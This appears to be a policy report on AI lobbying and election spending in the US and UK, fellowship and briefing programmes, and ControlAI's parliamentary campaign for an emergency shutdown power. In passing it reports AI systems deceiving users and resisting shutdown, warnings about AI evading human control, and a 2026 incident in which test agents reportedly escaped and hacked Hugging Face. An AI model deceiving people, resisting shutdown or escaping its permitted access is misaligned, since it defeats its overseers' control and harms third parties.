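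The gap in federal election spending narrowed quickly during 2026. By April 10, Transformer counted $8.15 million from "pro-innovation" groups and $3.56 million from "pro-safety" groups, a ratio of 2.3 to one. By July 9, Citation Needed put Leading the Future's network at $24.7 million and Public First's at $20.8 million, or 1.2 to one. Counts from late June differ on which side was ahead. Fortune (2026) put the pro-safety side ahead by nearly $28 million to $22 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put Leading the Future ahead by $26.3 million to $18.9 million on June 22.

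Bores's primary explains most of this change. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge. Public First's super PACs spent about $13.2 million on his race and Leading the Future's spent about $8.2 million. Without it, the July totals would have been roughly $16.5 million for Leading the Future and $7.6 million for Public First. Industry's super PACs still outspent the advocates' by about two to one in the rest of the country.

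Leading the Future also finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It can use this money to threaten or help candidates in 2028 without raising more. A narrow gap in spending therefore understates its advantage, particularly if legislators pay attention to what a group could spend against them.

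Neither network was among the largest spenders in American politics. Fairshake spent $166 million in the same elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies lobby every year, whether or not there is an election. Adu's *Paying for Power* reports that 11 leading social media and AI companies spent a combined $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The article is based on disclosure filings that the political reform group Issue One reviewed. Six of the companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists between them. The article wrongly attributes the super PAC Think Big to Meta, but this does not affect the lobbying figures.

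By Issue One's figures, it would take 80 charities, each lobbying up to the $1 million annual cap, to match the 11 companies' spending. Issue One did not count the safety-aligned groups' lobbyists or spending, so its figures can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two sides.

Advocacy nonprofits have no such cap, but their funds are limited. If the companies kept spending at their early 2026 rate, they would spend $80 million on federal lobbying in a year, about as much as Public First Action says it raised for all purposes in its first eight months.

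These comparisons exaggerate the amount of lobbying against AI rules because the companies' totals cover all their lobbying, whatever the subject. Meta's totals, for instance, include lobbying on privacy, competition, children's safety and liability for what users post.

Anthropic, one of the six companies, lobbies both for binding rules and for its own commercial interests, so its share of the 307 lobbyists cannot be counted wholly on either side. But the other five companies are so large that leaving Anthropic out would be unlikely to change the overall comparison.

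The company figures also leave out some industry lobbying, because trade associations such as TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce lobby for their members and file their own reports. Meta lists more than 100 associations and chambers of commerce that it belonged to or worked with in 2025.

### Access to British ministers

In Britain, the best available measure is who meets ministers. People with ties to ControlAI counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry outnumbered all other groups combined by 8.7 to one. Safety campaigners are only some of those other groups, so industry's lead over them alone must be at least as large.

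ControlAI has an interest in showing that companies dominate access to government, but the number of meetings is plausible. Transparency International UK has no stake in the dispute over superintelligence, and the elevenfold growth it found implies about 460 recorded engagements in 2025. Its count cannot be used to check the 8.7 to one ratio, which depends on how the compilers classified each organisation.

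Ministers may meet AI companies for reasons that have little to do with safety laws, such as wanting a company to build a data centre in Britain or sell software to the health service. A record that a minister met Google to discuss AI therefore does not show that Google argued against regulation.

The published records of ministerial meetings omit informal contact, so they probably miss some of the access of anyone who already knows the minister. They also omit meetings with backbench MPs and peers, and so miss most of ControlAI's work. The records therefore understate what the advocates do in Parliament, but they give a reasonable idea of how much less access advocates have than industry to the people who draft government bills.

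| Measure | Industry | Advocates | Ratio, industry to advocates | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced by the main US networks, including promises | $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 | 1.8 to 1 | The groups themselves |
| Raised by their super PACs, without internal transfers | $75.8 million by mid-October 2026 | $29.7 million by September 30, 2026 | 2.6 to 1 | Citation Needed and Transformer, from FEC filings |
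| The same, with Meta's state committees | $140.8 million | $29.7 million | 4.7 to 1 | As above; AllSides for Meta |
| Federal independent expenditures to July 9, 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | 1.2 to 1 | Citation Needed, from FEC filings |
| Total spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | 0.9 to 1 | Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit; Public First's own count for the advocates |
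| Federal lobbying, first quarter of 2026 | $20 million by 11 companies | Not counted | None | Issue One, from disclosure filings |
| Federal lobbyists, first quarter of 2026 | 307 at six companies | Not counted | None | Issue One, from disclosure filings |
| AI-related access to the UK science department | 8.7 | 1 (all non-industry voices) | 8.7 to 1 | Compilers with ties to ControlAI |

Industry's lead is greatest in routine lobbying of officials and legislators. The advocates have come close to matching industry only in elections, with a few very large donations and one exceptionally expensive race. They would find it much harder to match a permanent lobbying staff, which companies can fund from revenue every year.

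### Influence that money totals miss

Companies also influence policy in ways that don't appear in spending reports. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry might influence American regulation to its own benefit. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the funding or steering of academic research, nine the control of information, and seven the prestige of companies among officials.

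These interviews show what well-placed people have noticed, but they cannot measure how much any of it changed a law. The mechanisms are still plausible. A company that trains frontier models knows more about them than any regulator does, and it can decide which test results to publish. Officials who need its help to understand a model may come to see the risks as the company does.

Meta's list of outside relationships suggests how wide this influence could be. It includes trade groups and think tanks with very different politics, such as the Brookings Institution and the Cato Institute. It also includes the National Conference of State Legislatures, a membership body for the lawmakers whose AI bills Meta's committees were set up to counter. Meta cautions that working with an organisation does not mean endorsing its positions, and the organisations may not endorse Meta's.

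Some evidence suggests that industry does not control the information officials receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall than those from other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources.

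But citing more evidence does not necessarily bring more influence. Earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Written comments are also the most open part of the process, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in its comment.

Safety-aligned donors use some of the same methods. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 were several times what either super PAC network spent on the elections, and they influence which risks academics study and who becomes an expert on them. Critics who worry about companies funding the research that informs regulation can fairly worry about a foundation doing so too, although a foundation does not stand to profit from the result.

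The totals also exclude gifts to politicians outside election campaigns. According to the Campaign Legal Center, AI companies and executives were among the donors who gave millions of dollars to President Trump's inauguration after the 2024 election. The group argues that this bought them influence over policy.

Money is also more effective at blocking a law than at passing one. Advocates of a federal AI law must win over the House, the Senate and the president, while opponents need only one of the three. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future made a similar point after the election, citing the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Even with equal budgets, industry would have the easier task whenever it was content with no law. It loses that advantage when it wants Congress to override state laws, because it then needs the same majorities.

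Apart from money, the advocates' main asset is public opinion. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending. This prediction will hold only if voters care enough about AI to base their vote on it, which a poll about AI's harms does not measure.

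## Briefings and policy fellowships: does expert information change legislators' positions?

Legislators have to take positions on far more bills than they can study, and few of them or their staff have a technical background. Companies and advocates offer to help by briefing staff, writing reports and suggesting expert witnesses for hearings, and some donors pay for specialists to work inside government offices. Field experiments in American state legislatures suggest that such information can change which bills legislators support, but the effect seems to depend heavily on who delivers the information.

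### The shortage of technical staff

Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by June, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In Congress, two House members had just released an almost 270-page draft framework for frontier models. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff often come for help with no instruction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI."

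Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and over 23 years the office wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since built a technology team of more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers that team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

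Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that Congress might regulate. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but earns its revenue from selling chips, so its advice on export controls is hardly neutral. An office with no specialist of its own can't easily tell which parts of a briefing other experts would dispute, whether the briefing comes from a company or a safety-aligned group.

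In Britain, civil servants do more of the work of developing laws, so the government has concentrated on bringing expertise into its departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offers year-long secondments to people from industry, and the AI Security Institute can pay above the usual civil service limits, but neither measure gives backbench MPs technical advisers.

Legislators seem to support fewer bills on a subject when they lose a source of advice about it. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) studied a state legislature that had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. Afterwards, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored (publicly signed on to support) fell from 12.5 percent to 4.7 percent. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. Other things may have changed between the two sessions, so Zelizer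 went on to run experiments.

### How the fellowships work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity, places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, learning who makes policy in Washington and how to write for them. They then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years.

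Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. A job notice published by Rutgers lists a range of $78,000 to more than $190,000 for those starting in 2027. Zwetsloot said that Horizon avoids paying too much because it wants people who would later accept a government salary.

TechCongress, which former House staffer Travis Moore founded more than a decade ago, places technologists only in Congress and for a single year. It had placed 140 by February 2026, when another 16 had just begun, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One former fellow, Victoria Houed, worked in the House Speaker's office on a bill to expand broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Another, Lars Erik Schonander, helped a Senate committee draft proposals for renewing a research funding programme. Both contributed while the text was being written, unlike a lobbyist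 who asks for support once a bill is finished.

Fellows can also have influence after their placements end. About two-thirds of TechCongress's graduates have moved into public service or nonprofit work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending Horizon to donors, reports that everyone who completed Horizon's fellowship had stayed in policy or public service.

FAI works mainly with people who already have government jobs. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to meet AI companies. FAI and Horizon also ran a joint workshop in 2026. Many past participants have gone on to a fellowship run by one of the two organisations, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

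Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started Horizon's fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class in 2022. Horizon has since found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy individuals, so the filings don't show how many separate donors Horizon has.

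### The criticism that one donor had too much influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the main findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead work on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

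The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. But critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Lazzaro saw the programme as part of a wider effort by Silicon Valley to sway officials "quietly from the inside."

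The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made a similar case about export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, two fellows had worked on such controls. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a "conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

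Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and lets host offices direct fellows' work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to advance particular policies. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic predictions about AI.

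The argument that the fellows served the industry is weak. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but it is a foundation and does not sell AI models. Licensing, which Blumenthal favoured, would have restricted developers more than almost anything else Congress was considering.

The concern about a single donor's priorities is harder to dismiss. Horizon chooses whom to train, and people who give up a higher salary to work on AI policy are probably more worried about AI than the average engineer. A donor who shares their worries would not need to instruct them. Horizon's placements included nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, which is good evidence that it doesn't favour a party, but not that its fellows hold a balance of views on AI, because members of both parties worry about AI.

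Even so, a fellow's presence in an office doesn't show that the fellow changed anything. Senators who already care about AI are the most likely to want an AI specialist, so their bills might have looked the same without one. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had worked on the chip bill.

Without fellows, some offices would also depend more on company briefings. Kosar asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself", and Zwetsloot agrees that the government needs permanent staff. But voters tend to assume that Congress already employs too many people, so few members are willing to ask for the money.

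### When a legislative staffer does the briefing

Zelizer tested whether inside advice matters to legislators while working as an intern for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' issues. The experiment used 16 veterans bills, nearly all of those proposed that session. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random and explained them in a one-to-one meeting, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. The caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

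Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference was 5.0 percentage points after adjusting for each bill's popularity and each legislator's tendency to cosponsor, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. Each legislator received briefings on some bills and not others, so the result can't have come from briefing the keenest supporters of veterans.

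The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree, and seem to have led them to support bills publicly without winning over opponents. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often each legislator cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among legislators who did so at an average rate, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, but it made little difference among those who rarely supported the sponsor.

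Briefings could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. The sponsor later corrected the error, and 93 percent of the legislators who had received no briefing on the bill voted for it. Those who had heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This result comes from one bill that Zelizer singled out after the fact, so it is much less secure than the main finding.

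Some of the effect spread from one legislator to another. Combining this experiment with one from the following year, Zelizer found that sharing an office with a briefed legislator had almost 80 percent of the effect of being briefed. The effect spread only for bills that reached the floor, where legislators would have to vote and so had a reason to ask a colleague. A group that briefs one respected member may therefore influence several.

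But conditions in this legislature were unusually favourable. It had no committee devoted to veterans, and none of the 737 groups registered to lobby there represented them. Legislators therefore had few other sources of information on most of the bills, although powerful lobbyists opposed the one with the drafting error. In 2026, by contrast, most legislators who took an interest in AI could expect to hear from both camps.

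### When a lobbyist gives the same information

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether an outsider could achieve the same effect. They returned to the same legislature in March 2016 and worked with the same staffer, but added an outside advocate for veterans. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned at the legislature, knew many of its members and hosted a local television show. The researchers randomly assigned different legislators to the advocate and the staffer, who both presented the same information. Each met nearly all of their assigned legislators.

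Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills when they had received no briefing, 13.5 percent after hearing from the advocate and 26.7 percent after hearing from the staffer. Much of the staffer's apparent advantage was luck. The researchers also chose at random which four of the 16 bills to cover with each legislator, and two generally popular bills, which many legislators would have cosponsored anyway, came up disproportionately often in the staffer's meetings.

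The researchers corrected for this by comparing legislators' support for the same bill. The staffer's estimated effect then fell from about 10 points to 4.0, with a margin of error of about six points, so zero is well within the range. The advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 points, and the gap between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the staffer's information was influential and the advocate's was not. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, but its 4-point estimate is close to the 5-point effect from the year before, which makes it more likely that the staffer's briefings had a real effect. The evidence that insiders are more persuasive than outsiders is weaker, because the experiment compared only one staffer with one advocate, and one may have been better at explaining bills.

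The other three experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a northern state with a much better-staffed legislature. A private college's lobbyist ran two, and the president of a college trade association ran the third. They sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

| Experiment | Who gave the information | Measure of support | Without the information | With the information | Adjusted difference (standard error) |
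|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, March 2016 | Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| Southern state, March 2016 | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 points (3.1) |
| Northern state, May 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| Northern state, January 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
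| Northern state, March 2018 | Trade association president, by email | Tweets | 0% | 0% | 0.0 points (0.0) |

The percentages for the northern state represent very few people. In May 2016, the group without the research sheet sent six tweets and the group with it sent three. The college's lobbyist also asked every legislator to tweet, whether or not they received the research. The two experiments with this lobbyist therefore show that a fact sheet added little to a request, but they can't show whether the request had an effect. The 2018 experiment did not contact its control group, and nobody in either group tweeted.

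Cosponsorship is a better measure of a legislator's position than a tweet. Legislators cosponsor far fewer bills than they vote for, and sponsors use the signatures to show that a bill has broad support. But a cosponsor may do nothing more for the bill, and a legislator who doesn't sign may still vote for it. Neither measure would detect a private conversation with a committee chair or a change to a clause.

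The experiments also left out much of what lobbyists do. They began after the bills had largely taken their final form, and they covered only attempts to persuade ordinary members. The college's lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders in every case, so the researchers could not include the leaders. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence on which bills advance and what they contain than on how many members support them.

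Personal contact may matter more than information. Grose and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which lobbyists approached legislators' staff about an education item in a state budget. Camp and colleagues report that taking the staffer out for a meal raised legislators' public support by 12 points, while a meeting in the capitol building had no such effect. The meal could have given the lobbyist more time and attention, or made the staffer feel obliged to return a favour. The second explanation would be troubling for groups that say they only want to inform. FAI's dinners for policymakers and any company's hospitality offer some of the same advantages as these meals.

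### Getting legislators to pay attention to AI

A briefing can change minds only if a legislator or staffer agrees to listen. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested ways to get legislative offices to engage with information about AI. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. Some offices received only basic information about the think tank, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and others received a story. One story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and another was about competition between the US and China.

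Schiff and Schiff found that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the basic email, and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy among legislators in both parties.

Engagement here meant clicking on a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. The figures are also relative, so for every 100 offices that would have responded to the basic email, 128 would have responded to the expert one. The experiment shows that a nonprofit can win attention for AI cheaply, but a staffer who clicks on a fact sheet may still oppose the bills the nonprofit supports.

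Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, which suggests that legislators want information most when a subject is new to them. Legislatures with more staff also engaged more, so the offices with the least staff may be the hardest for advocates to reach.

Stories can reduce support for a policy, an effect that click counts don't measure. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) showed state legislators different messages in favour of public investment in childcare and asked whether they supported the policy. Some of the stories reduced support. In related research on the general public, members of the same team had found that a story about fairness between families increased support.

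Winett and colleagues argue that legislators are a different audience from parents because they have to weigh a programme's cost against other uses of the money. The result may not carry over to AI, since childcare is a familiar subject on which many legislators already have firm opinions. But it does mean that a message can do well with voters, or attract plenty of clicks, and still put off the legislators it is meant to persuade.

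### What outside groups can expect from a briefing

The veterans' advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on the experiment's list, with no detectable effect on cosponsorship. A safety-aligned group that asks a legislator to support a finished bill is in much the same position, and can expect little from the briefing alone, even if the meeting goes well and the legislator is friendly. Counting meetings is therefore a poor way to measure a group's influence.

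The group has better prospects with legislators who already lean its way but haven't acted. A legislator who is vaguely worried about AI may not know which bill to support or whether it has hidden drawbacks, and a clear explanation could be enough to make them a cosponsor. But passing a bill also takes votes from legislators who are not sympathetic, and Zelizer's results give little reason to think that information will win them over.

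On an unfamiliar subject, legislators are more willing to listen but less able to check what they hear. Standard theories of lobbying, which Camp and colleagues review, predict that legislators will discount advice from people whose goals seem extreme, unless they can verify it or have dealt with the adviser many times. This is a bigger problem for a group such as ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians on a ban on superintelligence, than for one that wants incident reporting, because staffers can look up past incidents but can't check forecasts about a system nobody has built.

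Groups can partly make up for this by using sources that legislators already trust. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a review by the head of an American education campaign group, recommends citing academic research and pointing to policies that other places have adopted. But Tran and colleagues cite a study which found that only 5 percent of the papers cited by congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks were cited by both sides. A briefing that persuades Democratic staff may therefore rest on work that Republican staff have never used, which is one reason to have conservative organisations such as FAI explain AI to conservatives.

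If insiders are more persuasive than lobbyists, a fellow could help a cause more than many outside briefings. That would strengthen the case for training specialists but also give the public more reason to care who pays them. Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts, who would have insiders' credibility without depending on a donor.

Advocates may also have less time to reach undecided legislators than the earlier experiments suggest. Schiff and Schiff held their webinar in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few state legislators had needed an opinion on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Many of the legislators who take office in January will already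 have told voters what they think about AI, and they will have to weigh what they learn in a briefing against those promises.

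## Briefing parliamentarians in the United Kingdom

Because UK law tightly caps election spending, British advocates concentrate on politicians already in Parliament. But an individual MP has less power than a member of Congress. The government decides most of what the House of Commons debates and usually has the votes to pass its own bills, so an MP outside the government can press ministers to act but can rarely get a law passed.

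ControlAI has built its campaign for a ban on superintelligence around briefing these MPs and their counterparts in the House of Lords one at a time. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in September a Labour MP introduced a bill the group had drafted. The government refused to support the ban. Ministers now warn about losing control of AI in terms similar to ControlAI's, but they have not introduced an AI bill of their own.

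### What backbenchers and peers can do

Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government or opposition post, can introduce private member's bills. One way is the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law in the main chamber. UK Parliament's *Order Paper for 26 October 2026* (2026), the Commons agenda for that day, allotted up to 20 minutes to such a speech and then the time until 7 p.m. to a government bill on unsafe cladding. The speech secures no time for the bill's later stages. Very few private member's bills become law, mainly because parliamentary time is so short, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

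An amendment has better prospects because it attaches to a government bill that already has parliamentary time. Ministers can usually defeat one in the Commons, but they have no majority in the Lords. In March 2026, despite government opposition, peers voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*). The Commons can reverse such votes, so they are most useful for winning concessions.

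Debates and questions do not change the law, but they require a minister to state the government's position. Many debates take place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the subject, according to *AI Safety Debate* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

### ControlAI's method

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing in September 2024, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, the adviser who ran the meetings. Staff contact as many MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as they can, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and help them use debates, questions and amendments.

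García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings by February 2026, including 140 introductory briefings. The politician attended 126 of these briefings, and the other 14 were with staff only. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, peers 35 percent and devolved legislators 22 percent. Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. García Martínez noticed little difference between parties. Politicians' backgrounds mattered more, such as whether they had trained in computer science or worked on environmental problems that also require countries to cooperate.

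The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

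The statement does not mention a ban. ControlAI argued for one later, once parliamentarians knew more about the issue. Starting with a milder request makes signatures easier to get, but a signatory may not support the group's main aim.

ControlAI also learned to suggest a next step early in the conversation. One parliamentarian had interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A backbencher can ask a written question or sponsor an amendment within weeks.

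The first ten or so signatures came slowly, because early supporters could not point to colleagues who had already signed. Growth was then steady until the campaign reached 40 or 50 supporters, when supporters began introducing ControlAI to other members and meetings became easier to arrange. García Martínez also credits outside events, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Because these became more prominent over the same period, it is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from supporters persuading their colleagues.

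### How many signatures came from meetings

The most detailed results come from a review that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. The review discloses this conflict of interest and recommends more funding for ControlAI. Outsiders can check many of the signatures, because ControlAI lists supporters' names on its website, but not how many people signed after a meeting.

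By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Ninety-three of the signatures came from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 came from the devolved legislatures. About three of the group's nine to 15 staff worked on briefing British parliamentarians. About 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

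At that rate, 160 meetings would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The true number is probably lower, because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. García Martínez's 126 introductory briefings with politicians, which run only to February, would account for about 61. A reasonable estimate is therefore that 60 to 80 people signed after a meeting, though not necessarily because of it, and that 45 to 65 signed without a meeting or before one.

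Emails from constituents account for only a few of the others. ControlAI's website helps people write to their representatives, and its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these emails alone produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. The rest presumably signed after getting an email from ControlAI or hearing from a colleague.

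ControlAI's success rate of nearly one in two is high for a group that started with cold emails, but it does not measure how many people the meetings persuaded. Politicians who agree to discuss human extinction with a campaign group are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore the invitation, and ControlAI's campaign, unlike the American experiments on briefings, had no comparison group.

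### The emergency shutdown amendment

The campaign's supporters soon raised the issue in Parliament. On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that may evade human control. The minister agreed that advanced AI had become relevant to national security, but said the MI5 warning was not about panic or science fiction (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). Later that month, the government said in answer to another Lords question that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

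In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services. ControlAI helped Sobel draft the amendment. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, seriously weaken national security or severely harm human life on a large scale.

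The amendment would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Ministers would have had to give operators as much notice as possible of a shutdown order, so that they could challenge it in the High Court. After an incident, operators could not have reopened until they had taken steps to reduce the risk and begun monitoring for further incidents. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including John McDonnell of Labour and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister.

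The power would have covered only data centres and systems in the UK, so a minister could not have used it to stop an attack running on servers in Virginia. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, made a narrower case for the power, arguing that the UK is not sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on threats that arise within its borders.

The Commons evidently did not add the power to the bill, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who also supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the peers' call for emergency powers. The government rejected the idea on September 11, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects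 call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). This is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch for protection, but being able to stop an attack from a British data centre would still be useful.

On October 19, the government proposed its own AI amendment to the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help ministers understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, and further regulations will set out the details after consultation with industry.

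Critics disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test the models of companies anywhere in the world, after very little parliamentary scrutiny. Jack Miller of the security firm HelmGuard considers it too weak. Miller wrote in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent, but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister could not immediately give one. Both criticisms are possible because much depends on regulations that ministers have not yet written.

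Miller adds that many people trace the clause to an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ControlAI's supporters had been asking for AI powers in this bill since March, which may have made ministers more willing to act, but the timing suggests that the incident mattered more.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

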